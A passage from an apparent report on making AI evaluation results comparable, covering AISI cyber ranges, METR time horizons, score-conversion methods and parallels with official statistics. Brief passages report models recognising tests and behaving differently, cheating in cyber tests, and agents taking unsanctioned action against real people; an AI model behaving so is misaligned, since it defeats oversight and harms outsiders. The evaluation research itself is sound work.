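A reference makes the result easier to interpret, because readers may not know whether 2 percent is high for such a test. It also makes grades depend on the choice of reference, which has nothing to do with the system being graded. If MLCommons adopted a safer reference at 1 percent, a system at 2.5 percent would fall from Good to Fair without changing. Statistical offices face the same problem when they change the base year of an index, and they usually recalculate the old series. The broad bands also hide differences, since systems at 1.1 and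 2.9 percent would both be graded Good under the current reference.

Applying a common standard for harm is easier than agreeing on one. AILuminate's grades measure compliance with MLCommons' standard, which may differ from a developer's own policy. In October 2025, MLCommons released an early version of a jailbreak benchmark, which compares each system's results under attack with its results on plain requests. Using each system as its own baseline removes some of the disagreement about which requests count as harmful.

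### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have run joint tests partly to see whether they would get the same results. In an exercise led by Singapore, their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tested two open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in ten languages. Safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English and varied by language and type of harm. The automated grader also agreed with human reviewers more in some languages than in others. A gap between an English score and a Swahili score could therefore come from the model, the translation or the grader, even if the instructions were identical.

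In the network's next exercise, which AISI announced in July 2025, the institutes tested agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. They focused on how to run such tests rather than on ranking models. Settings such as the token limit mattered for some tasks and models but not others, which makes a common protocol hard to write.

The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice. That month, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. Two institutes working together can check each other's setup, but a joint result gives readers only one estimate. Readers would learn more about whether the institutes' results are interchangeable if each tested the same model separately and they then compared results item by item.

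### A cyber range with a head start

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing whether a model can carry out an attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest range so far, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The results below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

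| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, and describes GPT-5.6 Sol as the control model. A control is informative only if it faces the same conditions as the models it is compared with. A setup error gave the Astra models extra starting access, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes as a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, its failures still show that the newer models are better at this task, but all the results apply to an easier network than AISI intended. If it didn't, the error may explain part of the gap between the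 models.

AISI could settle this by rerunning the test with identical access for both generations. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 12 more runs would take about $2,000 of computing, which is little compared with the five months it took to build the range. Until then, anyone quoting the comparison should mention the error, as a statistical office would flag a figure collected under the wrong procedure.

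Other evidence makes it unlikely that the head start explains the whole gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the same two generations on the company's own tests of real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. The improvement is clear, but much smaller than the jump from never to always in AISI's results. When a test is scored only as solved or unsolved, a moderate gain in ability can produce a very large gain in score.

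The same range can't show which of the Astra models succeeds more often. Even with 12 successes in 12 attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 78 percent at the one-sided 95 percent confidence level, and with 11 in 11 it could be about 76 percent. The two models still differ in time and cost, but AISI would need a harder range to compare their success rates.

### METR's old and new series

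METR, like AISI, expresses models' abilities as time horizons, but uses a success rate of 50 percent instead of 80. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks that both people and AI agents attempted. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR then fits a curve to each model's results. With t as the time a skilled person needs for a task, the curve can be written as:

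chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

The horizon, e^(a/b), is the task length at which this chance is 50 percent. METR estimates a and b separately for each model. The horizon is measured in human time, however long the model takes.

If every human time were twice what it should be, every horizon would double, but the ratio between two models' horizons and the doubling time (the period over which the best horizon doubles) would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found roughly this pattern. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every variation in the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. He could not test whether METR used stronger people on harder tasks, which would distort long tasks more than short ones and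 could change the trend.

Changing the tasks changed the estimated trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, raising implied annual growth from about tenfold to about seventeenfold. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and acknowledged that the quantity it was estimating had changed slightly.

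METR handled the change much as a careful statistical office would. The models it tested on both task sets serve as a bridge study. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the old and new series separately, so users can compare two models within one series without mixing task sets, and it provides the raw data and analysis code. The old series ends with models from November 2025, so comparisons that include a later model require the new series or an adjustment.

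A correction can also change some models' results more than others. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modeling mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent, and earlier models' by less. Recent models' horizons were more sensitive to modeling choices because the best models could already do most of the tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

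In November 2026, METR added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That figure lies well inside the old interval for Opus 4.6, so readers can't tell from the two published numbers alone how much models improved between them. Testing Opus 4.6 on the new tasks would show the size of the improvement.

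Measuring progress in hours can also mislead readers about the size of a gain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

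### What the tester can't hold equal

The same tools and instructions may suit one model better than another. METR slightly modified its agent software for two OpenAI models, o1 and o1-preview, according to Epoch AI. In AISI's cyber tests, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about seven months on a simulated attack called The Last Ones. AISI warned that it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it had not tuned them for the tests, The Decoder reports. Some of the seven-month gap could therefore come from this lack of tuning.

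If the tester tuned each model separately, the scores would depend on the tester's skill and effort with each one. Testers could set the same limit on staff time for each model and report two scores: one using the same software for every model, and the best score they obtained. If both scores rank the models in the same order, unequal elicitation probably doesn't explain the ranking.

Testers also have unequal access to models without safeguards. One developer can supply its model with safeguards off, as OpenAI did for the cyber range, while a tester using a competitor's public API may get refusals that lower the score. Testers should report refusals separately from failed attempts and avoid ranking models they tested with different levels of access.

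Models can sometimes recognize that they are in a test. OpenAI reports that this awareness has influenced the results of alignment tests, which look for harmful behavior rather than ability. Suppose two models each misbehave 10 percent of the time when they don't recognize a test and never when they do. If the first recognizes 80 percent of tests and the second 10 percent, they will misbehave in 2 and 9 percent of tests, respectively. The first will look more than four times as safe, although the two may behave identically in ordinary use.

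It is difficult to hide a test from the model taking it. In April 2026, AISI described running an AI agent in a closed environment and trying to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Cheating can raise a score, so a tester may need to read records of what each model did before treating a higher score as greater skill.

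### The price of central testing

AISI can provide comparisons that readers couldn't assemble from system cards. In spring 2026 it gave GPT-5.5 the same difficult hacking tasks as Claude Mythos Preview, and Digital Today reports average success rates of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. That gap is small, since even with 100 independent tasks each rate would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The result suggests that the two models were roughly level on those tasks, and neither company could have improved its result by choosing an easier test.

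Testing several developers' models takes specialists and time. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. METR says limited capacity can delay its measurements or make it skip a release. AISI built the Zero Energy test with a security firm, and the two Astra models solved it the first time they tried. A central tester may therefore have to replace its hardest test every few months and link the new results to the old ones. AISI has released a tool that keeps running a test only until the results are precise enough. This should save some computing but won't shorten the months spent designing tests.

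A body that tests every developer's most dangerous capabilities must also be able to contain all of their models, and a weakness in its systems could affect every comparison it runs. During one routine cyber test, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. It has since changed its security arrangements and says that work remains.

Testers also rely on the companies they assess for access. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier in the month the two published their results, after OpenAI allegedly broke Anthropic's terms of service. An independent institute is less likely than a rival to lose access over a commercial dispute, but without a legal right to test, it still needs the developer's cooperation to test anything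 beyond the public product.

A developer that cooperates with an outside evaluator can also restrict what the evaluator publishes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access but kept the right to redact non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing. Readers therefore know the public argument is incomplete, but they can't repeat the analysis or compare the evidence with another company's. Statistical offices also withhold confidential records, but they can usually publish the totals and the method.

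Central tests are also narrow. METR's original paper found that horizons can differ by a large factor between kinds of task and between groups of people used for comparison, so a model's horizon on software tasks is weak evidence of its horizon on biology tasks. AISI notes that its ranges lack active defenders. It expects to test other companies' models on its newest ranges, but the Zero Energy results so far cover only OpenAI's. A central body could widen coverage by running a small common set of tests on every major model and asking developers to run the same set alongside their private tests. Comparing the two sets of results on the common tests would show how closely each developer's procedures match the central body's, which could help analysts interpret the private scores.

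## Converting scores from one test to another

Two developers could keep their own tests and still publish comparable figures if someone could convert scores on one test into scores on the other. Statisticians measured this kind of conversion for causes of death by coding the same death certificates under two classification systems. The equivalent for AI tests is running the same model on both tests.

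### One scale for models and tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used such models to put dozens of capability tests on one scale. They assumed that one number describes each model's capability (C), and that two numbers describe each test: its difficulty (D) and its slope (α), which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score of model m on test b is

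score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. Much weaker models score close to zero and much stronger ones close to 100 percent. The equation comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. They normally apply it to single questions, called items, but Ho and colleagues used each model's overall test score because many AI testers don't publish question-level results.

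The following scores are invented:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not tested |
| Model B | 73% | 27% |
| Model C | Not tested | 50% |

Assume that both tests have a slope of 0.1, and call the easy test's difficulty 100. Model A scored 50 percent on it, so A's capability is also 100. For other scores, the equation can be turned round:

C = D + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α

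Model B scored 73 percent on the easy test, which puts its capability about 10 points above that test's difficulty, at 110. It scored 27 percent on the hard test, which puts it 10 points below that test's difficulty, so the hard test's difficulty is 120. Model C scored 50 percent on the hard test, so its capability is also 120. Models A and C both scored 50 percent and took no test in common, but C is 20 points more capable. By the same equation, A should score about 12 percent on the hard test and C about 88 percent on the easy one.

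This conversion depends entirely on model B, the only one that took both tests. If B is unusually weak on the hard test, the test will look too difficult and C will be rated too highly. One shared model also isn't enough to estimate the hard test's slope. If the slope were 0.2, the hard test's difficulty would be only 5 points above B, C would drop to 115, and A's expected score on the hard test would be 5 percent instead of 12. A second shared model would make it possible to estimate the slope, and with many shared models, their individual peculiarities should partly cancel out.

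The 100 was an arbitrary choice, and so was the easy test's slope. Expected scores would stay the same if we added 50 to every capability and difficulty, because the gaps between them wouldn't change. They would also stay the same if we doubled every capability and difficulty and halved every slope. Analysts therefore have to choose where the scale starts and how big a unit is, as Celsius did using the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues gave one old test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

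### How far off the predictions are

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 tests, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and test. Among tests with more than 40 scores, it explained 81 percent of the variation in scores on average. The estimated capabilities explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithms of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62 percent for single tests. When the researchers dropped tests at random, the estimated pace of progress stayed close to the original figure.

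The most useful check for conversion is how well the equation predicts a score that the researchers left out of the fit. The mean squared error was 0.0098, so a typical prediction missed by about 10 percentage points. That error matters little when tracking progress from models that score 5 percent to models that score 90 percent, but it is far larger than the gaps between most published safety rates.

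Epoch AI, where several of the paper's researchers work, keeps the scale up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 tests according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the two reference points are now models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also gives the expected scores on two tests that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

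| ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

This is close to a concordance table for scores. A model that scores 39 percent on WeirdML should score about 25 percent on ARC-AGI, and one that scores 59 percent should score about 72 percent. The conversion can't be a fixed number of points, because it subtracts 14 points in the first row and adds 13 in the last.

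Real models' scores differ from those in such a table. In older data that Epoch AI published with a chart of expected scores, Claude Opus 4.1 and a version of OpenAI's o3-mini have almost exactly the same ECI, 138.6. But on a set of mock math competition problems, Claude scored 40 percent and o3-mini scored 64 percent. Converting their ECIs into scores on that test would have given the same result for both.

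A single capability score can't show that models specialize in different tasks. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On the software tests alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable scores 167. A high ECI also doesn't guarantee good performance outside the tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that neither of the two models at the top of the index met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real work tasks.

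The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 of them and refit the equation to produce Cyber ECI. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace, so users can't compare long-term progress in hacking with progress in mathematics. They can still see whether a model does better in one domain than expected from its general score. This makes Cyber ECI a reasonable way to summarize many tests of one dangerous capability, if enough models have taken them.

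According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party reference page, Anthropic adapted the public ECI code and added its own tests, most of which outsiders can't run. Too few results link these internal tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's internal ECI values can't be compared directly with the published ones, even though both use the same equation.

### Two models with 59 percent

Conversion can fail even between two forms of one test. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virus laboratories. A model picks one answer to each question in the single-answer form and must select all the correct statements in the multiple-answer form. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59 percent in the single-answer form, but o1 scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44 percent in the multiple-answer form.

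A conversion table can give only one value for a score of 59 percent, so it can't give both 35 and 44. A fitted curve would give a value near 40, which is wrong for both models. Someone who had only the single-answer scores would conclude that o3 was no better at virology than o1, and no statistical method could recover the difference from those two scores.

Slight differences between the two forms' question sets may account for some of the nine points, and sampling error for more. With 300 questions, a score of 59 percent has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points either way, so the two models may not have been exactly level in the first place. A likely reason for the rest is that the forms test different skills. A model can often find a single answer by ruling out the implausible ones, but in the multiple-answer form it has to judge every statement correctly. If o3 was better at that, its single-answer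 score would barely reflect it.

Developers could avoid this problem by saving each response and running both forms on a few models before withdrawing those models, since it is too late to do so afterward.

### Do refusals fit on one scale?

The Rosetta Stone method works only if enough models have been scored on several tests, the scores mainly reflect one ability, and testers obtained the scores in comparable ways. All three conditions are hard to meet for safety metrics.

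Public safety tests overlap substantially in the models they cover, but many no longer separate those models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 of 77 models safely handled more than 95 percent of the requests in one well-known set. Scores this close to the limit convert badly. In the invented example above, scores of 98 and 99 percent on the easy test correspond to about 87 and 93 percent on the hard one, so a one-point grading error becomes a six-point error after conversion. Epoch AI includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent. The prompt-injection rates of 0.21 and 0.41 percent that OpenAI and Anthropic reported would not count toward that minimum. The developers' private tests have no overlap unless someone runs them on the same models.

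Researchers have tested the second assumption most directly. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses to eight safety tests from up to 192 models and estimated each model's ability on each test. A single factor explained only 47 percent of the variation in these abilities. Three factors, which the researchers called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 percent.

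Models that did well on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, also did well on SORRY-Bench, a similar test, with a correlation of 0.89, so converting scores between the two might work for rough purposes. But models that did well on either tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. The scale that links these tests therefore measures how strict a model is, and a developer can raise its model's score on that scale by making the model refuse more of everything. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness, so a HarmBench score is almost no help in predicting whether a model's answers are true.

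The third factor is less certain. It rests on two tests, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which are the only two of the eight that the researchers graded by matching strings of text. This shared grading method may explain some of what the two tests have in common. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three from their data.

A single safety test can measure several things at once. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. About half of the items are direct harmful requests, a quarter place the request inside a longer context, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. A statistical model that gave each AI model a separate ability score for each type of item predicted held-out responses better than one that gave it a single score. The copyright score differed most from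 the other two, probably because even a model that doesn't refuse can reproduce a song only if it memorized it in training.

Stewart and colleagues then checked whether the items worked the same way for different developers' models. They matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal ability and found 13 items that one company's models still handled better. When they matched the models separately on each type of request, only 1 remained. Most of the apparent differences between the companies may therefore have come from combining three types of request into one score. The comparison used 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, so it could easily have missed smaller differences, and matching by type can also hide real ones.

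No single conversion factor works for models that are strict in one category and lax in another. Suppose model A complies with 2 percent of chemical requests and 10 percent of cyber requests, and model B does the reverse. One test is 80 percent chemical and 20 percent cyber, and the other is 20 percent chemical and 80 percent cyber. Model A's overall compliance rate rises from 3.6 percent on the first test to 8.4 percent on the second, while model B's falls from 8.4 percent to 3.6 percent.

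| | Mostly chemical test | Mostly cyber test | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.6% | 8.4% | 2.33 |
| Model B | 8.4% | 3.6% | 0.43 |

Applying a conversion factor measured on model A to model B's 8.4 percent would give almost 20 percent, more than five times the true figure. This is a realistic worry because developers train their models to follow different policies.

Adaptive attackers undermine the third assumption. The equation gives each test a single difficulty for all models, but an automated attacker that learns from each refusal gives each model different prompts, so the difficulty also depends on the model. The scores alone then can't show whether a model resisted well or the attacker performed badly. When a model had taken a test under several settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest score, which makes sense for measuring what a model can do. For an attack success rate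 (ASR), the highest figure reflects the strongest attacker and the lowest makes the model look safest, so the choice would have to depend on which attacker the user cares about.

Spagliardi and colleagues fitted six safety tests separately, and argue that it makes little sense to validate one against another when they target different harms. One of the six measures knowledge related to biological weapons and counts wrong answers as safe, so a model that knows little looks safer than a knowledgeable one that would refuse to help. Conversion is more promising between two tests of the same behavior than between any two tests labeled "safety".

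### Matching categories without matching scores

Developers and researchers also sort harms into different categories. MLCommons uses 12 hazard categories for its AILuminate benchmark, HarmBench has seven, and AIR-Bench 2024 has 314. A mapping between two taxonomies works like the concordance tables between industry classifications. It can show that HarmBench's single category for chemical and biological harm covers two categories elsewhere, or that one developer has no tests for a hazard that another covers.

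A table that converts between industry classifications links categories in which statisticians count the same kind of thing, such as workers, but matching categories of harmful requests can contain requests of very different difficulty. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of direct requests about cybercrime and 70 percent of those inside a longer context. If 80 percent of one test's cybercrime requests are direct, the model refuses 90 percent of them. If only 20 percent are direct in another test, it refuses 75 percent. The model's scores differ by 15 points even though the two cybercrime categories map one-to-one.

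HarmBench has two taxonomies for the same items, one by subject and one by type of request. Stewart and colleagues found that the two taxonomies predicted models' responses about equally well. A mapping based only on subject would therefore leave out the type of request, which affects the score about as much.

Labels can also mislead about what a test measures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues listed Do-Not-Answer with HarmBench under harm refusal, but in their results it belonged with TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. Mapping the tests by their stated subject would have put it in the wrong group.

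Taxonomy mappings are still worth making because analysts need them to decide which scores to try converting. The conversion itself requires results from models that were run on both tests.

### A proposed bridge study for two developers

The following proposal draws on evidence from official statistics and AI testing, and all its figures are invented. Developers A and B each publish one attack success rate (ASR) for chemical weapons and another for cyberattacks. Each developer uses its own attack programs, graders and private requests. They want to know whether a reader can convert A's rates into B's.

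Developers A and B should first remove every difference they can correct by calculation. If A allows ten attempts and B allows one, A can recalculate its rate for a single attempt from its saved attempts. They should also agree on which safeguards to include, since a conversion factor measured on models without them would not apply to a finished product. The study then has to estimate only the effect of differences in the requests, attacks and graders.

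Next they choose about eight anchor models that both will test. Four could be open-weight models from other companies, which nobody can change or withdraw once testers have downloaded them, and the other four would be older models, two from each developer. The set needs to range from weak to highly resistant models. Testers should check that the company is still serving the same version of any model they reach through an API. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this by comparing new responses with stored ones, and correctly identified 13 of 14 models.

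Both developers run their full procedure on every anchor model. Attack programs get the same computing budget for each model and start afresh each time, so nothing they learn from one model carries over to the next. Halfway through, the two teams swap procedures, as statisticians did with the American unemployment surveys, so that nobody mistakes differences between the teams for differences between the procedures.

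Both graders then score all the saved responses, and people label a sample from each anchor model to check them. For one model and the chemical category, the results might be:

| | A's grader | B's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from A's procedure | 4% | 6% |
| Responses from B's procedure | 8% | 12% |

The developers would have published 4 and 12 percent for the same model. B's grader raises the rate by half with either set of requests and attacks, and B's requests and attacks double it with either grader. If the bottom right figure were 20 percent, the effects would depend on each other, and the developers would have to look at the responses to find out why.

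Multiplying by three works for low rates but would turn 40 percent into 120 percent. Converting the odds, or successes divided by failures, is safer. Here the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3, which turns 40 percent into 69 percent. This method is equivalent to the Rosetta Stone equation with the same slope for both tests. That assumption can be checked using the range of anchor models.

The developers calculate this factor for each model and each category separately:

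| Anchor models | Factor, chemical | Factor, cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Other companies' models | 2.9 to 3.4 | 1.9 to 2.2 |
| Developer A's older models | 3.1 to 3.5 | 5.2 to 5.8 |
| Developer B's older models | 3.0 to 3.3 | 0.6 to 0.8 |

The chemical conversion factors agree well enough to publish a single factor of about 3.2, but the cyber factors don't. Each developer's models resist that developer's own attacks unusually well, perhaps because the developer trained them against similar attacks. If the developers published the outside models' cyber factor of about 2, a reader would convert a 1 percent cyber rate for one of A's models to about 2 percent, but B's procedure would give more than 5 percent.

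The developers should set the rule for deciding whether to publish a conversion factor before they see any results. One possible rule is to leave out each anchor model in turn, estimate the factor from the others, and use it to predict B's rate for the missing model from A's. The developers publish a factor only if every prediction is within a factor of 1.5 of the measured rate and the conversion factors for the two developers' own models differ by no more than sampling error would explain. Otherwise, they declare a break for that category and publish the two rates side by side, marked as not comparable, with the anchor results beneath them.

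Estimating the conversion factor precisely takes a large sample. With 500 goals in each test, success rates of 4 and 12 percent mean 20 and 60 successes. The odds of success then differ by a factor of 3.3, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.9 to 5.5. With 5,000 goals in each test, the interval would run from about 2.8 to 3.9. Developers could save money by dropping requests that every model handles the same way. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen items could estimate a model's overall score on some public tests with less error than ten random ones. But such a short test can't measure a rate of 1 percent, so it would be more useful for choosing anchor models than for estimating the factor.

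The newest models are the hardest to convert. If 0.2 percent of attacks succeed against one of them, a test with 500 goals will produce about one success, which is too few to measure a factor. The developers would have to use a factor from less resistant models and assume that it still holds at much lower rates. They could test part of that assumption by comparing the factors for their most and least resistant anchors, and by giving each goal many attempts under both procedures, which raises the success rates enough to measure. They would also need to repeat the study whenever either developer changed its requests, attacks or grader, adding a recent model to the anchors each time.

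## How official figures are enforced, and who could enforce AI safety figures

A bridge study can convert one developer's rate into another's only if both developers report their test results honestly. Official statistics also depend on honest reporting, as Greece's misreported deficit figures showed. The European Union added enforcement powers afterward, but the case doesn't show how well each one worked, because the EU and Greece changed several things at once.

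### Greece's deficit figures

EU countries are supposed to keep their government deficits within 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), and they send their deficit and debt figures to Eurostat twice a year. By the 2000s their output harmonization was backed by law, and they all had to follow one accounting manual, the European System of Accounts.

In March 2004 Greece reported deficits for 2000 to 2003 that were all well within the limit. Six months later, after questions from Eurostat and a fiscal audit by the Greek government, Greece replaced them with figures that all exceeded the limit. The table uses data from the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010).

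| Deficit for | Reported first | Revised to | Increase (points of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.0% (March 2004) | 4.1% (September 2004) | 2.1 |
| 2001 | 1.4% (March 2004) | 3.7% (September 2004) | 2.3 |
| 2002 | 1.4% (March 2004) | 3.7% (September 2004) | 2.3 |
| 2003 | 1.7% (March 2004) | 4.6% (September 2004) | 2.9 |
| 2008 | 5.0% (April 2009) | 7.7% (October 2009) | 2.7 |

Greece had left military spending worth 1.9 percent of GDP out of its figures for 2000, which accounts for most of that year's revision. Eurostat found that the Greek authorities had broken the accounting rules on eleven issues. The Commission opened legal proceedings, which it closed in 2007 after Greece took corrective measures. Between March 2005 and October 2008, Greece reported its 2004 deficit eight times, with results from 6.1 to 7.9 percent of GDP. One fall, from 7.9 to 7.3 percent, came when Greek statisticians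 raised their estimate of GDP, the denominator.

In April 2009 Greece reported a deficit of 5.0 percent for 2008, and Eurostat validated and published it. In October Greece sent two different sets of figures within three weeks, and the second raised the 2008 deficit to 7.7 percent. The European Commission concluded that the Greek authorities had deliberately misreported figures in 2009.

The revision for 2009 is better known. Greece had planned a deficit of 3.7 percent, but in October it expected 12.5 percent. The figure rose to 13.6 percent by April 2010 (MNI 2010), and Eurostat published 15.4 percent that November. The first number was a plan, and a recession and election-year overspending had since enlarged the real deficit, so much of the increase isn't evidence of misreporting. The revision for 2008 is better evidence because that year was already over when Greece first reported its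 deficit.

The European Commission traced the misreporting to the way Greek officials compiled the figures. The finance ministry, which had the most to lose from a high deficit, compiled the tables for central government. The national statistical office compiled those for local government and social security, and was not independent of the ministry. Officials sometimes passed on figures by telephone, with no written record of who had supplied them. At a meeting in November 2009, the Greek officials agreed that this arrangement could not keep political interference out of the figures.

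Greece and Germany had the same manual, which defined "deficit" exactly, so none of this was caused by a poor definition. With a common definition, honest producers know what to report, and everyone else has a standard for judging whether a figure is wrong. But it doesn't stop a producer with a stake in the result from reporting a different figure. An AI developer that has promised not to release a model above some attack success rate is in a similar position to a finance ministry facing a 3 percent deficit limit.

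### From checking tables to checking ledgers

Eurostat had visited Greece ten times since 2004 and publicly expressed reservations about its figures five times. Greece was also the only country to have received Eurostat's more intensive "methodological visits". But Eurostat could check only whether the tables were plausible and followed the rules. It had no audit powers, and its inspectors were supposed to deal with the services that reported the deficit and stay within "the purely statistical domain". According to the European Commission, the rules relied on countries cooperating in good faith and made no provision for fraud.

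After the first Greek case, the Commission asked for regular in-depth visits to every country and a general right to information. EU governments, whose figures Eurostat would be checking, agreed to a weaker version in 2005.

Council Regulation 679/2010 gave Eurostat more powers in July 2010. When Eurostat sees significant risks in a country's data, its staff can now examine the accounts of central, regional and local government bodies, including the underlying accounting records. In 2011 the EU added fines of up to 0.2 percent of GDP for countries that misrepresent their deficit or debt, intentionally or through serious negligence. In 2015 the Council fined Spain €18.93 million because the region of Valencia had failed to record health spending.

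Eurostat lifted its reservation about Greece's figures in November 2010, after another methodological visit. This can't be credited entirely to the new powers, because Greece had also created a new statistical office under a new law, and its lenders were watching the accounts closely as a condition of their loans. The European Commission expected stronger powers to reduce the risk of false figures but not eliminate it.

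Instance-level data is the closest equivalent to a ledger for AI tests. Suppose a developer reports an attack success rate of 1 percent, or 100 successes in 10,000 attempts. An auditor has experts read a sample of 300 from the 9,900 responses that the developer's grader marked as safe, and they find that 9 are harmful. At that rate of 3 percent, about 297 of the 9,900 are probably harmful, which would make the true attack success rate close to 4 percent. With a sample of 300 the estimate is rough, from about 2.4 to 6.6 percent, but even the low end is more than twice the reported figure.

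This check works only if the records are complete. A developer could run a test five times and hand over only the best run, much as Greece left some military spending out of its accounts. Developers could prevent this by registering each run with an outside body beforehand, so that an auditor would know how many to ask for.

### A voluntary standard and the price of borrowing

Governments sometimes publish better figures without a legal threat. In April 1996, after a financial crisis in Mexico, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) launched the Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS). Subscription is voluntary, but countries that subscribe agree to publish certain economic data on a fixed schedule, announce release dates in advance and post metadata on how they compile each series. A less demanding scheme, the General Data Dissemination System (GDDS), followed in 1997. The hope was that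 investors would charge lower interest to governments whose finances they could see.

Economists have tested this with bond spreads. A spread is the extra interest a government pays compared with a very safe borrower, and it rises when investors think default is more likely. An early panel study of 26 emerging and developing countries found that subscribing to the SDDS lowered the spread on new bonds by about 20 percent. Moretti studied the IMF's transparency measures with monthly data on 18 emerging markets.

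One weakness of those results is that well-run countries may be more likely to join. If a government improves its budget and subscribes in the same year, its spread would probably have fallen anyway. The bias could also run the other way, since some governments join during a crisis as part of an IMF program. De Resende and Loyola repeated the earlier work with newer data in 2015 and found that subscribing either did not significantly improve a country's access to international markets or even worsened it.

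Choi and Hashimoto (2017), in *The Effects of Data Transparency Policy Reforms*, tried to deal with the problem in two steps. They first looked at the quarters around each subscription for signs that a country's economy had been improving or deteriorating beforehand, and found little. They then compared spreads within a short window before and after each subscription, using this equation:

spread of country i in quarter t = αᵢ + ηₜ + γXᵢₜ + λRᵢₜ + error

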